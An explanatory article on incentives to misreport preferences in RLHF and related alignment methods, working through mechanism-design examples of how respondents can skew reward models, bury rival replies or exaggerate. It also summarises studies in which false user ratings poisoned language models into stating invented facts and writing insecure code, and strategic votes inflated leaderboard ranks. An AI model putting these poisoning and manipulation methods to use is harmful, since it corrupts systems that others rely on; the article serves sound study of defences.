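# Eliciting truthful preferences from stakeholders for AI alignment

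## What is asked, of whom, and what a truthful answer is

Preference elicitation for AI alignment is the practice of asking people how an AI system should behave and then shaping the system by their answers. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, rely on it because nobody can write down in advance everything that makes a reply tactful, safe or useful, but most people can say which of two replies they prefer. Their answers change what the system does or what they earn, and either effect can give people a reason to answer falsely. Economists have studied the same problem in auctions and elections for more than fifty years, in a field called mechanism design. A mechanism is a rule that turns people's reports into an outcome and, in some cases, payments.

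### From a question to a trained system

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people judge favourably. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes its running example from PRISM, a dataset of people's verdicts on chatbot replies. The prompt was a question about who the South African president is. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, so a recent source is worth checking. The respondent preferred the reply about Ramaphosa. The respondent was answering a preference query, which is a request to compare, rate or choose among outputs.

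Developers fit a reward model to many such verdicts. This is a function that scores replies so that the ones people chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. When several people have judged the same pair, someone also has to decide how to combine their verdicts. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, treats this as a separate step, with majority rule as one option. Training then adjusts the policy, the rule the system uses to choose replies, to raise the average score. Developers subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from the starting model, because optimisation without it tends to exploit errors in the reward model.

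One variant, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and fits the policy directly to the comparisons. In another, Constitutional AI, a language model makes the comparisons by applying written principles. People still choose those principles, so the problem of whom to ask and whether to believe them moves to that earlier stage.

Getting from verdicts to scores takes an assumption about how choices relate to preferences. The common one is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance that a person picks reply A over reply B depends only on the difference between the utilities r(A) and r(B) that the two replies have for her:

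P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose reply A has utility 2 for someone and reply B has utility 1. The formula converts this gap of 1 into a probability of about 0.73, so over a hundred comparable pairs she would pick the A-like reply about 73 times. Utilities of 7 and 6 give the same probability. Comparisons therefore reveal the differences between utilities but not their levels, as Liu and colleagues point out. Fitting a reward model amounts to running the formula backwards, so 73 choices in a hundred imply a gap of about 1, and 95 in a hundred imply a gap of about 2.9. A respondent can therefore make a mild preference count as a strong one by choosing the reply she prefers more consistently than she otherwise would.

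### One assistant, three stakeholders

Suppose a public health service offers a health-advice assistant to everyone in a region. Its operator must decide how cautious the replies should be, on a scale from 0, where the assistant answers every question directly, to 10, where it sends nearly everyone to a clinician. Three stakeholders (people affected by the assistant's behaviour) want different settings: a patient who lives two hours from the nearest clinic wants 3, a pharmacist wants 5, and an emergency doctor wants 10. Each is worse off the further the setting is from their number. Because they all share one assistant, at least two of them will get a setting they did not want.

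Stakeholders care about the outcome, which tempts them to misreport their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of people who do so systematically to make a language model favour their own views. Such people need not use the system themselves. The emergency doctor in the illustration may never ask the assistant a question, but she cares about the advice other people get before they reach her ward. A Stanford textbook chapter, *Aggregation*, calls such preferences "nosy". It notes that most classical theory assumes they don't exist, but finds them everywhere in AI, for instance in the wish that nobody should be able to obtain bomb-building instructions.

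Annotators, whom a developer hires to judge outputs, may care only about the pay and the effort. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, assume that annotators maximise expected payment. The developer then has to worry about what they call uninformed strategies, in which the report doesn't depend on what the annotator saw. An annotator might always choose the left-hand reply, for example, or flip a coin. With a flat fee per comparison, an annotator earns as much for clicking at once as for reading two long replies about chest pain.

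Ordinary users care about how the assistant will serve them in the future. A user who finds referrals tiresome might mark down all of them, even the sound ones, hoping the assistant will stop making them.

People don't always fit neatly into these categories. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists annotators, users and red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its faults) as people who may have reasons to steer a model. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) models paid crowd workers who may misreport for long-term influence as well as for payment. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists inattention, strategy and ideology as things that can distort an annotator's answers, and adds that the platform's contracts affect who answers. Asking which motive dominates is still useful because the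 remedies differ. For example, a bonus for careful reading has no effect on a stakeholder who has read both replies carefully and deliberately picks the worse one.

### When the system serves only its teacher

Someone teaching a system that will serve only her has little reason to lie to it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this situation as a game between a human and a robot, now often called an assistance game. Only the human knows what she wants, but both receive the same payoff. Misleading the robot would make it worse at getting her what she wants, so she has a strong incentive to teach it.

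Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example involving office supplies. The human goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot sees her choice and then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. If only her own move counted, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But two staples would lead the robot to infer that she strongly prefers staples and to make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her, whereas one of each leads it to make 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 on her own move but gains her 4.1 on the robot's. In the equilibrium they compute, she makes one of each whenever a paperclip is worth between 41/92 and 51/92 to her (roughly 0.45 to 0.55). If she considered only the immediate reward, she would do so only at exactly 0.5.

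Her choice gives the robot a better estimate of her preferences than a literal report of her favourite would, so it is not deceptive. A learner that takes every choice at face value will misread people who are trying to help it, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say designers should expect experienced users to choose this way. The result assumes that the person knows her own preferences and that the system works for her alone, and both assumptions can fail in real cases.

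The second assumption fails when the three stakeholders share one health assistant. The operator aims at some combination of their preferences, perhaps the average, while each stakeholder still cares only about getting the setting they want. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) observe in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* that the game is then no longer fully cooperative. A patient who wants 3 can claim to want 0 to pull an average towards 3, and telling the operator what she really wants would only help it reach a compromise she likes less.

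### What the question is for

Whether an answer is false depends on what question the respondent was supposed to answer. Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotation and argues that developers rarely say which one they intend.

Annotators in the extension role stand in for designers who lack the time to judge every case. The researchers behind InstructGPT, OpenAI's early model trained with RLHF, acknowledged this, writing that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they counted it against applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Judgments in the evidence role count because they track something independent of the designers, either a fact or the views of a community. Coyne places Anthropic's early RLHF work here because its researchers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement. Answers in the authority role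 bind because of who gives them. Coyne compares the respondents to a "mini-legislature", which can settle a dispute without claiming to have found the correct answer. He thinks a lone annotator lacks this standing but a representative group might have it, if the developer consents to it.

Coyne's concern is with legitimacy and with the design of the pipeline, but each role also implies a standard of truthfulness. Applied to the illustrative health assistant, with evidence split by what it is evidence of, the standards look like this:

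| Role | Sample question | Truthful answer | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Which reply best fits the service's policy? | The reply the respondent thinks the designers would choose | Designers' own labels |
| Evidence about facts | Given what you know, is this reply medically safe? | The respondent's actual belief | Agreement among respondents |
| Evidence about a community | Would most people here find this reply too cautious? | The respondent's actual estimate of what others think | Neither of the above: a community can be divided |
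| Authority | How cautious should the assistant be? | The setting the respondent actually wants | Neither of the above: people may legitimately differ |

Whether a choice is an honest answer depends on what the person was asked to do. Suppose the pharmacist thinks the service's policy is too timid and picks the bolder reply. She has answered truthfully if the operator asked her as one of the people entitled to decide, but if the operator asked her to apply the policy, she has wrongly substituted her own preference for it, however sincere she was. The emergency doctor, asked whether a reply is medically safe, may use this factual question to influence the assistant's behaviour, saying no to a reply she believes is safe because she wants the assistant to be more cautious.

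Vague instructions make it hard to tell whether annotators are answering truthfully. InstructGPT's annotators had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne argues that such wording leaves people unsure whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own sense of the words. He suspects this is partly why annotators so often disagree. An operator who sees them disagree may therefore mistake honest answers to different questions for dishonesty.

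### Three standards for a mechanism

Nobody can inspect a respondent's preference directly, so theorists define truthfulness through incentives, asking whether the mechanism ever rewards a false report. Let t be one respondent's true preference, r any other report she could make, R everyone else's reports, f the mechanism, and u her utility, net of any payment.

A mechanism is **strategyproof** if, for every r and every R,

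u(f(t, R)) ≥ u(f(r, R)).

In a strategyproof mechanism, no one can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. *Approximate Strategyproofness* (Lubin and Parkes, 2012) lists practical advantages of this, including that nobody needs to guess what others will say and that an operator can honestly advise people to tell the truth. One strategyproof mechanism for the health assistant is to pick one of the three people at random and adopt the number that person reports. A report matters only if the person who made it is picked, and then the truth gets them exactly what they want. But this is a poor way to set medical policy, because one time in three the whole region gets a 10. Better mechanisms are hard to find, since impossibility theorems from voting theory rule out most of the attractive ones unless people's preferences have some special structure.

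A mechanism is **approximately strategyproof** if, for every r and every R,

u(f(t, R)) ≥ u(f(r, R)) − ε,

where ε (epsilon) is a stated small amount that caps the gain from misreporting. Suppose the operator averages reports between 0 and 10, and a respondent loses one unit of utility for every point between the setting and her ideal. With 1,000 respondents, one report moves the average by at most 0.01, so ε is 0.01 and lying is hardly worth the bother. With three respondents the same bound is 3.3, which is no protection at all. Even a tiny ε limits only what one person gains, and the damage from many people lying can be large. If 500 of the thousand want 5 and report 0, the average falls by 2.5 points.

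A mechanism has a **truthful equilibrium** if, for every r,

E[u(f(t, T)) | t] ≥ E[u(f(r, T)) | t],

where T stands for the others' true preferences and E for the average over what the respondent, knowing her own preference t, believes those might be. *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2013) uses a condition of this form. The change from R to T is the whole difference: truth is now her best answer provided that the others are truthful too. Imagine two annotators who earn a bonus when their verdicts match. If each takes her own impression as a good guide to her colleague's, both may do best by reporting it. If one of them always clicks on the left-hand reply, the other earns most by doing the same. Chen and colleagues therefore also require that truth-telling pay at least as well as any other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy. Lubin and Parkes are sceptical of the weaker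 standard in general, because it works only if the designer has guessed people's beliefs correctly.

The two relaxations can also occur together. *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents* (2026) caps the gain from untruthful behaviour at ε, but only in expectation and at equilibrium, which is a much weaker guarantee than the same cap for every possible set of reports.

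All three definitions need to account for noise. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person who favours A with probability 0.73 will pick B about 27% of the time without any intention to mislead. Kleine Buening and colleagues handle this by defining truthfulness by the pattern of answers. A respondent is truthful if her choices follow the probabilities implied by her own utilities, and misreports if they follow those implied by some other set of utilities, so no single answer can be a lie. Chen and colleagues instead define truthfulness for each answer. The annotator forms a noisy impression of which reply is better, and she is truthful if she reports that impression. Since the impression can be wrong, one odd answer doesn't prove dishonesty under this definition either.

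An honest answer doesn't always express a preference. *Aggregation* cites doctors whose prescribing changes over the day as they tire, and predicts that annotators' answers will change similarly in long sessions. Other respondents have no view and pick an answer to be obliging. A strategyproof mechanism doesn't improve either kind of answer, because neither respondent was answering strategically.

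## Working out what a respondent gains from a false answer

To find out whether a training rule rewards false answers, take one respondent and hold everyone else's reports fixed. Run the rule on each report she could make, and judge every outcome by what she really wants. Her gain from misreporting is the utility of the best outcome on that list, minus the utility she gets by telling the truth:

gain = max over r of u(f(r, R)) − u(f(t, R))

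As before, t is the respondent's true preference and R is the others' reports. Researchers who train auction rules with neural networks call the gain from a false answer "regret", and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* also uses this term. A single case with a positive gain shows that a rule isn't strategyproof.

### Moving an average

Suppose the operator of the example health assistant sets its caution level by averaging the three reports. The patient wants 3, the pharmacist 5 and the emergency doctor 10, so honest reports give a setting of 6, one point too cautious for the pharmacist. For an average of 5, the three reports must sum to 15. The other two sum to 13, so she can get the setting she wants by reporting 2 instead of 5.

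With n respondents, a person who wants t and faces other reports summing to S should report nt − S. For the patient, this is 9 − 15 = −6, which is off the scale, so her best option is to report 0, which lowers the setting from 6 to 5. The doctor would like to report 22, but her honest 10 is already the top of the scale, so she gains nothing by lying. In this case, the limits of the scale stop only the person with the most extreme view from exaggerating.

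If all three respond to one another, they settle on reports of 0, 5 and 10. The setting is then 5, and none of them can improve on it by changing only her own report. The pharmacist ends up telling the truth, because the patient's lie has already moved the average to where she wants it. If each person loses one unit per point of distance from her ideal, the group's total loss is 7, compared with 8 under honest reporting, so the group is slightly better off. If losses grow with the square of the distance, the total is 29 instead of 26, and the group is worse off. An operator therefore has to work out the harm from a lie separately from the liar's gain.

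An evaluator can gain from the same lie when rating single replies. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, describe an evaluator who thinks a reply deserves 3 out of 10 and suspects that two others will give it 6. An honest 3 would produce an average of 5. A 0 would lower the average to 4, which is closer to the 3 she thinks is right. A −3 would bring the average to exactly 3, but the scale doesn't allow it.

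That example assumes that the evaluator cares about the average rating. Kleine Buening and colleagues think it more realistic to assume that people care about the policy that training produces. An evaluator who wants the average to be 3 will exaggerate her rating only enough to reach it, but one who wants the assistant never to give this reply has no reason to stop there.

### Burying a rival reply

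Most RLHF data consists of comparisons, and developers usually pool them without recording who made which. In *Understanding Hidden Context in Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the answers but is missing from the training data, such as differences between annotators or between the criteria they applied. They proved that standard preference learning implicitly combines answers across hidden contexts by a voting rule called the Borda count. With three options, the Borda count gives an option 2 points for each voter who ranks it first, 1 for each who ranks it second and none for each who ranks it last.

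The link between comparisons and points is fairly simple. Someone who ranks three replies A, B, C will choose A over both of the others and B over C. A therefore wins two of her comparisons, B wins one and C wins none, which are exactly the Borda points. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to pooled comparisons means choosing scores under which each reply's expected number of wins equals its actual number. If every pair comes up equally often, the reply with the most wins must get the highest score. (If some pairs come up more often than others, the order can change, even with unlimited data.)

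Now suppose three people rank the replies A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C. The two want B to win. They already rank B first, so they can't give it any more points, but they can take points away from A by claiming that it is worse than C:

| What the two report | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report B, A, C (the truth) | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| One reports B, C, A | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Both report B, C, A | 6 | 7 | 2 |

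With one liar, B ties with A instead of losing, and with two, B wins. Each liar gives only one false answer, in the comparison between A and C, which doesn't involve B. All five answers comparing A and B are honest, and three of them favor A. Yet Bradley–Terry scoring of the data falsified by two liars gives B about 1.55, A about 1.24 and C 0, which implies that a random respondent prefers B to A with probability 0.58.

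The lie has more effect when there are more replies to rank. A respondent who honestly ranks B first and A second gives B a lead of one point over A. If she moves A to the bottom, the lead becomes 2 points with three replies but 19 points with twenty. The extra replies can even be near-copies of C, because she can still rank each one between B and A. Conitzer and colleagues expect near-identical replies to be common in chatbot data, and they point out that such "clones" badly affect the Borda count.

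In the talk *Preference Learning in Alignment*, one of the researchers behind the Borda result also concludes that annotators have an incentive to "game their preferences".

### Exaggerating every preference

Burying a rival means giving a plainly false answer, but under some rules a respondent can gain without ever choosing the reply she likes less. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove this for pooled RLHF when people's utilities are linear. A person's utility for a reply is then a weighted sum of its measurable features, such as length or caution, and her preferences are a list of weights. She answers comparisons by the Bradley–Terry model, so she sometimes picks the reply she likes less.

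Pooled RLHF fits a single list of weights to everyone's answers. Wojtowicz and colleagues first show that the resulting system gives each person the same welfare, on average, as a much simpler procedure: for each question, pick one of the people who labelled it at random and answer as that person would. This requires the questions in deployment to come up as often as they did in training. If each person also supplies a constant share λ of the labels on every question, her welfare splits into two parts:

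her welfare = λ × (welfare from a system trained on her report alone) + (welfare from the others' reports)

She can't change the part that comes from the others. To raise her own part, she can multiply all her weights by some number greater than 1 and answer as if those were her real preferences. This makes her more likely to pick the reply she prefers on every question. A larger multiplier always does better, so there is no best report.

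Take an illustrative case with one type of question, where a patient prefers a direct answer to a referral by 1 unit of utility. Two other respondents are indifferent and choose each reply half of the time. All three supply equal shares of the labels:

| Multiplier the patient applies | Chance she picks the direct answer | Chance the system gives it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the truth) | 73% | 58% |
| 2 | 88% | 63% |
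| 3 | 95% | 65% |
| 5 | 99% | 66% |

A real respondent doesn't need to choose a multiplier. She can pick the direct answer every time, which corresponds to an infinite multiplier and brings the system to 67%. Checking her answers one by one wouldn't reveal a false one, because she chose the reply she prefers each time. But she has misreported how strongly she prefers it.

A respondent gains little from a false answer if many people answer. Her gain on each question equals her share of the labels, times the difference in utility between the two replies, times the chance that she would have picked the worse one. The product of the last two can't exceed about 0.28, so a person who supplies one label in a thousand gains at most 0.00028 units of utility per question. She might still answer falsely, since always picking the reply she prefers has no downside for her.

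The outcome gets worse when everyone exaggerates. Suppose the patient prefers the direct answer by 3 units and the other two mildly prefer a referral, by 0.2 units each. With honest answers, the system gives the direct answer 62% of the time. If all three always pick their favourite, this falls to 33%, although the direct answer is better for the group by 2.6 units in total. When the two mild respondents answered honestly, they sometimes chose the direct answer, which showed how little they cared. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that in the worst case, where a few people care strongly and most weakly prefer the opposite, the share of welfare lost can come arbitrarily close to 100%. They didn't find this pattern in four datasets of real choices (about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot replies), where the losses were limited.

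Once everyone answers with complete consistency, nobody can exaggerate any further, and Wojtowicz and colleagues show that pooled RLHF is then strategyproof in their model. Their model assumes that the system chooses between two replies with the probabilities that the fitted scores imply. In the Borda example, the system always gives the reply with the highest score, which is why completely consistent respondents still gained by lying.

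In the same five-person example, whether lying pays off depends on how the system chooses replies. Suppose the two people who prefer B have utilities of 2 for B, 1 for A and 0 for C. If the system always gives the top-scoring reply, their lie replaces A with B and each of them gains 1. If the system instead chooses within each pair by the fitted probabilities, the lie helps them by making it pick B over A 58% of the time instead of 40%. But it also makes the system pick C over A 22% of the time and C over B 18% of the time, where before it never picked C. Across the three pairs, each liar loses a total of 0.4. In RLHF, the weaker the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the closer the policy comes to always giving the top-scoring reply. An operator therefore can't judge the incentive to lie from the reward model alone.

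### How much damage one liar can do

Respondents can also gain from false answers when a method keeps track of individuals instead of pooling their answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues examined two such methods, both designed for people who disagree. Pessimistic Social Welfare picks the policy with the highest total utility, using cautious estimates of everyone's preferences. MaxMin-RLHF picks the policy that is best for whoever does worst under it. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove in Proposition 3.3 that neither method is strategyproof, even when the developer has enough data to estimate every reported preference perfectly.

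The proof uses two respondents and two replies. In the case of the illustrative assistant, suppose a patient cares only about brevity and a doctor only about referral advice. Reply a scores 1/2 on both features, and reply b scores 3/4 on brevity and 0 on referral advice. If both report honestly, the total is 1 for reply a and 3/4 for reply b, so Pessimistic Social Welfare picks a. Now suppose the patient falsely claims to dislike referral advice as much as she likes brevity, when she is actually indifferent to it. Her reported utility for a falls to 0, which lowers a's total to 1/2. Reply b's total is still 3/4, so b wins, and the patient's real utility rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

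The same false claim defeats MaxMin-RLHF if the doctor cares half as much about each feature. When both people report honestly, reply a gives each of them 1/2, and reply b gives the patient 3/4 and the doctor 3/8. The method picks a because the person who does worst gets 1/2 under a and only 3/8 under b. After the lie, the patient appears to get 0 from reply a, so the method picks b.

Kleine Buening and colleagues show in Proposition 3.4 that under Pessimistic Social Welfare a single liar among k respondents can destroy almost all the available welfare. In a numerical version of their construction, eleven people answer, and nobody may report a weight above 1. Ten care about accuracy, each with a weight of 0.1. The eleventh wants replies to mention a product she sells, with a weight of 1. Nobody cares about polite sign-offs.

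| | Accuracy | Product | Sign-offs | True total utility | Reported total after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply a | 0.9999 | 0 | 0 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| Reply b | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99995 | 0.01 | 0.99995 |

If the seller reports her real preference, reply a wins easily. Reply b barely mentions her product, so even a weight of 1 on product mentions adds only 0.01 to its total. But reply b has many polite sign-offs, so she claims to care only about those, with the full weight of 1, and reply b wins narrowly. She gains 0.01, while the other ten lose nearly everything they would have gained from reply a.

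The example shows what is possible, but it depends on the ten honest respondents caring so little that their weights add up to exactly 1, the most that one person may report. If each had a weight of 0.101 instead of 0.1, reply a would win despite the lie. If each cared about accuracy with the full weight of 1, it would take about ten liars to defeat them. The construction covers any number of respondents only because each honest person cares less as their number grows. Kleine Buening and colleagues also add up utilities in this proof, although they define welfare as an average. Averaging would divide the absolute loss by eleven, but the group would still lose 99% of what it could have had.

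The damage one person can do with a false answer depends on how strong a report the rule allows, relative to the combined strength of everyone else's honest preferences. A routine question about wording, on which most people have mild views, is therefore easier for one person to distort than a question they feel strongly about.

### Searching for lies in a complicated rule

All of these lies came from rules simple enough to solve by hand, but with a neural reward model, an auditor has to search for profitable lies. In work on learned auctions, the usual method starts from some report, changes it slightly in whatever direction raises the bidder's true utility, and repeats until no small change helps. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* warns that this can understate the gain, because the search may stop at a lie that is better than its neighbours but far from the best. Some rules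 that looked safe during training failed when researchers searched harder. Starting from many different reports and searching for longer both help, but the largest gain found is still only a lower bound on the real maximum.

The search takes more computation in RLHF, because testing each new report means training again, or at least refitting the reward model. The auditor can start with lies that work against simpler rules: report the end of the scale, rank the strongest rival last, never choose the less preferred reply, and praise an irrelevant feature that the favourite reply has a lot of. The auditor should also retrain the policy and judge the lie by the replies it gives, since the same lie can help the respondent under one way of choosing replies and backfire under another.

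### What the liar has to know

So far we have assumed that the liar knows the rule and everyone else's reports. That assumption is fair for testing whether a rule is strategyproof, but it doesn't tell us whether a real person could find the lie. To judge that, we need to calculate her expected utility over everything she thinks possible, rather than her utility from a known outcome. Some of the lies keep much more of their advantage than others when she is uncertain.

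The pharmacist needs fairly good information about the other two reports to gain much from lying when the reports are averaged. Suppose she thinks they might sum to 9, 13 or 17, each with probability one third. Reporting 2 still beats reporting 5, but it brings the setting only 0.33 points closer to her preference on average, compared with a full point if she knew the sum was 13. If the sum is 9, the lie lowers the setting to 3.67, when the truth would have given her 4.67. If her best guess were that the others average exactly 5, she would do best to tell the truth.

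The patient needs to know much less. Reporting 0 is her best move whenever the other two reports sum to at least 9, so she only needs a good idea that the others want more caution than she does.

Uncertainty about the rule also affects the pharmacist and the patient differently. Suppose neither knows whether the operator will use the average or the median (the middle report), which is one of the repairs for exaggeration. Under the median, the pharmacist's report of 2 makes the setting 3, which is two points worse for her than the 5 she would get by telling the truth. She gains only one point from lying under the average, so the lie is worth it only if she thinks the average is more than twice as likely as the median. The patient's report of 0 leaves the median at 5, just as the truth would, and she doesn't lose by lying under the average either.

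Burying a rival is risky for someone who misjudges which replies could win. Suppose the two people who prefer B tell their lie, but the other three aren't the voters they expected. Two rank the replies A, C, B and one ranks them C, A, B. With honest reports, A would win with 7 points, and B and C would have 4 each. The lie cuts A to 5 and lifts C to 6, so the liars get the reply they like least. With utilities of 2, 1 and 0, they would gain 1 in the case they expected and lose 1 in this one. If these are the only two possibilities, lying raises their average utility when they think the case they expected is more likely. The risk is smaller if C is so bad that nobody could want it, so an operator who adds obviously poor replies to the pool makes this lie safer.

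The lies in Kleine Buening and colleagues' two propositions don't require detailed knowledge when there are only two replies. In each case the liar prefers reply b, and her false report either makes b look better or makes a look worse, so it can only change the result in her favour, whatever the others say. She does need to know which features the replies have. If there were a third reply, the seller who praises polite sign-offs might end up with one that has even more of them and doesn't mention her product.

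Exaggeration under pooled RLHF requires the least knowledge of all. In the model of Wojtowicz and colleagues, a respondent gains by exaggerating no matter what the others report or how large her share of the labels is. Hiding other people's answers from her would therefore not change her incentive to exaggerate. She needs only to realise that consistent answers count for more, and she may well exaggerate without thinking of it as a strategy.

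Conitzer and colleagues accept that people may have less reason to vote strategically when they don't know how others will vote or which rule will apply. But they say designers often can't guarantee such ignorance, and they compare relying on it to protecting a computer by keeping its workings secret. Stakeholders may belong to the same patient group or professional body and know each other's views well, and operators of public systems may have to publish their rules.

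Respondents can also learn by trial and error which false answers benefit them. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes research on repeated auctions in which the seller adjusts the rules after seeing earlier bids. Bidders can learn to exploit these adjustments without fully knowing how the seller makes them. A stakeholder who answers in several rounds, and sees how the assistant changes after each one, has a similar opportunity. This is separate from anything she might gain by steering later questions.

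## Judging how much misreporting to expect

An operator may know that respondents could benefit from a false answer without knowing how many will give one. Some respondents don't notice that a lie would benefit them or decline to tell it, and others tell lies that only hurt themselves. Most measurements of misreporting come from outside AI alignment, from people who use recommendation services and people who apply for university places and hospital jobs.

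### Users who train their own recommendations

Music and video services learn from their users' clicks, usually assuming that a click shows only what the user thought of the item. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) drops this assumption and models the user and the platform as players in a repeated game. The platform first commits to a method of turning its beliefs about the user into recommendations, and the user, who knows the method, chooses how she will respond. In each round the platform recommends something, she reacts, both receive a payoff, and the platform updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. A naive user reacts in whatever way is best for her in that round, while a strategic user chooses reactions that bring her the best recommendations in the long run.

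Suppose a user would get 1 unit of utility from watching a cat video. If she watches it, the platform will show her ten more, worth 0.2 each because she tires of them. If she skips it, she will get ten varied videos worth 0.6 each. Watching brings her 3 units in total and skipping brings her 6. A naive user watches the video, but a strategic user skips it, and the platform infers that she doesn't like cats.

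Cen and colleagues show that this behaviour can help a platform that keeps the same algorithm, provided its interests are close enough to the user's, because she gives it cues it would otherwise miss. But her clicks reflect how she behaves under that algorithm, so they can mislead a platform that uses them to train a different one. Waiting longer before using the data doesn't help in this model, because she cares about which recommendations she eventually gets, not how soon she gets them. A developer who collects ratings of one chatbot and trains its successor on them runs a similar risk.

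In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people behave like this by building a music player and recruiting 750 people online. They analysed 657 of them, after excluding people who had technical problems, failed attention checks or produced extreme values. Each participant had two five-minute listening sessions, in which the player chose songs at random. The researchers told half the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about what the general population likes. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and told the rest nothing about the weighting.

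Participants who had heard that likes mattered rated 11.7 songs on average, and those who had heard that listening time mattered rated 6.4. Participants who expected recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who didn't, and skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds. They also used the pause, back and scroll controls more, although the researchers had never mentioned these. Cen and colleagues see this as evidence that participants weren't just doing what they thought the researchers wanted.

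Most of this isn't misreporting, however. Participants gave more or less feedback, and the researchers had no way to tell whether any particular "like" was false. Participants who expected recommendations also didn't react more strongly to the information about the algorithm than those who had nothing to gain, which fits badly with the idea that people were acting in their own interest. Cen and colleagues call this result surprising. Perhaps some participants wanted to be useful. A helpful person who hears that the algorithm learns from listening time has less reason to use the "like" button, whether or not she will benefit.

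The survey after the experiment comes closer to measuring misreporting. Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithm or "hide" things from it. One gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated because they wanted to hear more punk. Others avoid liking songs they enjoy so that similar ones won't fill their feed. The researchers had ChatGPT sort the answers in ten separate sessions, and on average it classed 47% of participants as definitely strategic, 28% as not strategic and 25% as unclear. The 47% is rough, because it has a standard deviation of 19 percentage points and the question suggested examples of the behaviour. The earlier theoretical paper cites the same line of work as finding that over half of users do this.

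Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023), in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, expect much less misreporting. They think strategic behaviour by users, if it exists at all, is "likely to be relatively limited". They argue that few users will think through how a whole recommendation system might react to them, and that those who try to influence it will often just be promoting a musician or news outlet they like. This is a position paper, and it offers no measurements to support that judgment.

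The disagreement is partly about what the word "strategic" means. Boutilier and colleagues wouldn't call the punk fan strategic. They would say that someone who picks a track she doesn't like to get better ones later is only planning ahead, as long as she believes the service is trying to serve her. They would be more likely to call a user strategic if she thinks the service is pushing content on her and tries to stop it. But in both cases, a developer who trains on the ratings is training on a false one.

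They do expect strategic behaviour from the people who supply content, who have to think about what their competitors will do. The stakeholders of the illustrative health assistant are more like these suppliers than like music listeners. The emergency doctor wants to change what other people are shown, and she knows that the patient wants to change it in the opposite direction. Evidence about listeners therefore probably understates how much she would misreport.

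### What a few determined people can do

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, showed that a single user could change a language model for everyone by giving false ratings, using only the prompts and rating buttons that every user has. The changed models stated invented facts and wrote insecure code, while their scores on a general benchmark barely changed. Hillel and colleagues tested two small models, with about 7 billion parameters each, and no deployed system. In one set of tests, the false feedback made up a tenth of 2,000 training examples, a far larger share than one user of a popular chatbot could supply. But they cite research suggesting that the number of malicious examples matters more than their share. If so, a large pool of honest users would offer less protection than it seems to.

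Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, studied public leaderboards that rank language models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous replies. These rankings use the Bradley–Terry model, so voters can bury rivals much as they can under the Borda count. The researchers simulated adding strategic votes to a public dataset of about 100,000 votes. Many models rose two or three places with strategic votes amounting to less than 2% of the total. With up to 10,000 strategic votes, some models rose as many as 20 places.

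In both studies the researchers played the attacker, so the results show what is possible but not how common it is. Some people do attack systems that learn from the public or repeat what it tells them. In March 2016 Microsoft withdrew Tay, its Twitter chatbot, within a day of its launch because users had got it to post racist messages. But those users wanted to provoke Tay in front of an audience, and an operator can't estimate from one notorious case what share of respondents to a consultation will lie. Such cases are more useful for deciding how much damage a single hostile respondent should be able to do.

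### Misreporting when the truth is the best answer

The most reliable counts of misreporting come from matching markets, which assign applicants to schools, courses or jobs. Many of them use deferred acceptance. Each applicant submits a ranked list, and the algorithm first applies to her top choice. Each programme provisionally keeps the best applicants it has room for and rejects the rest. The algorithm then applies for each rejected applicant to the next programme on her list, where she can displace someone it ranks lower. This repeats until no rejected applicant has any programmes left on her list.

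Under deferred acceptance, an applicant loses nothing by ranking a long shot first. If it rejects her, she competes for her second choice on the same terms as if she had ranked that choice first. The mechanism is therefore strategyproof for applicants.

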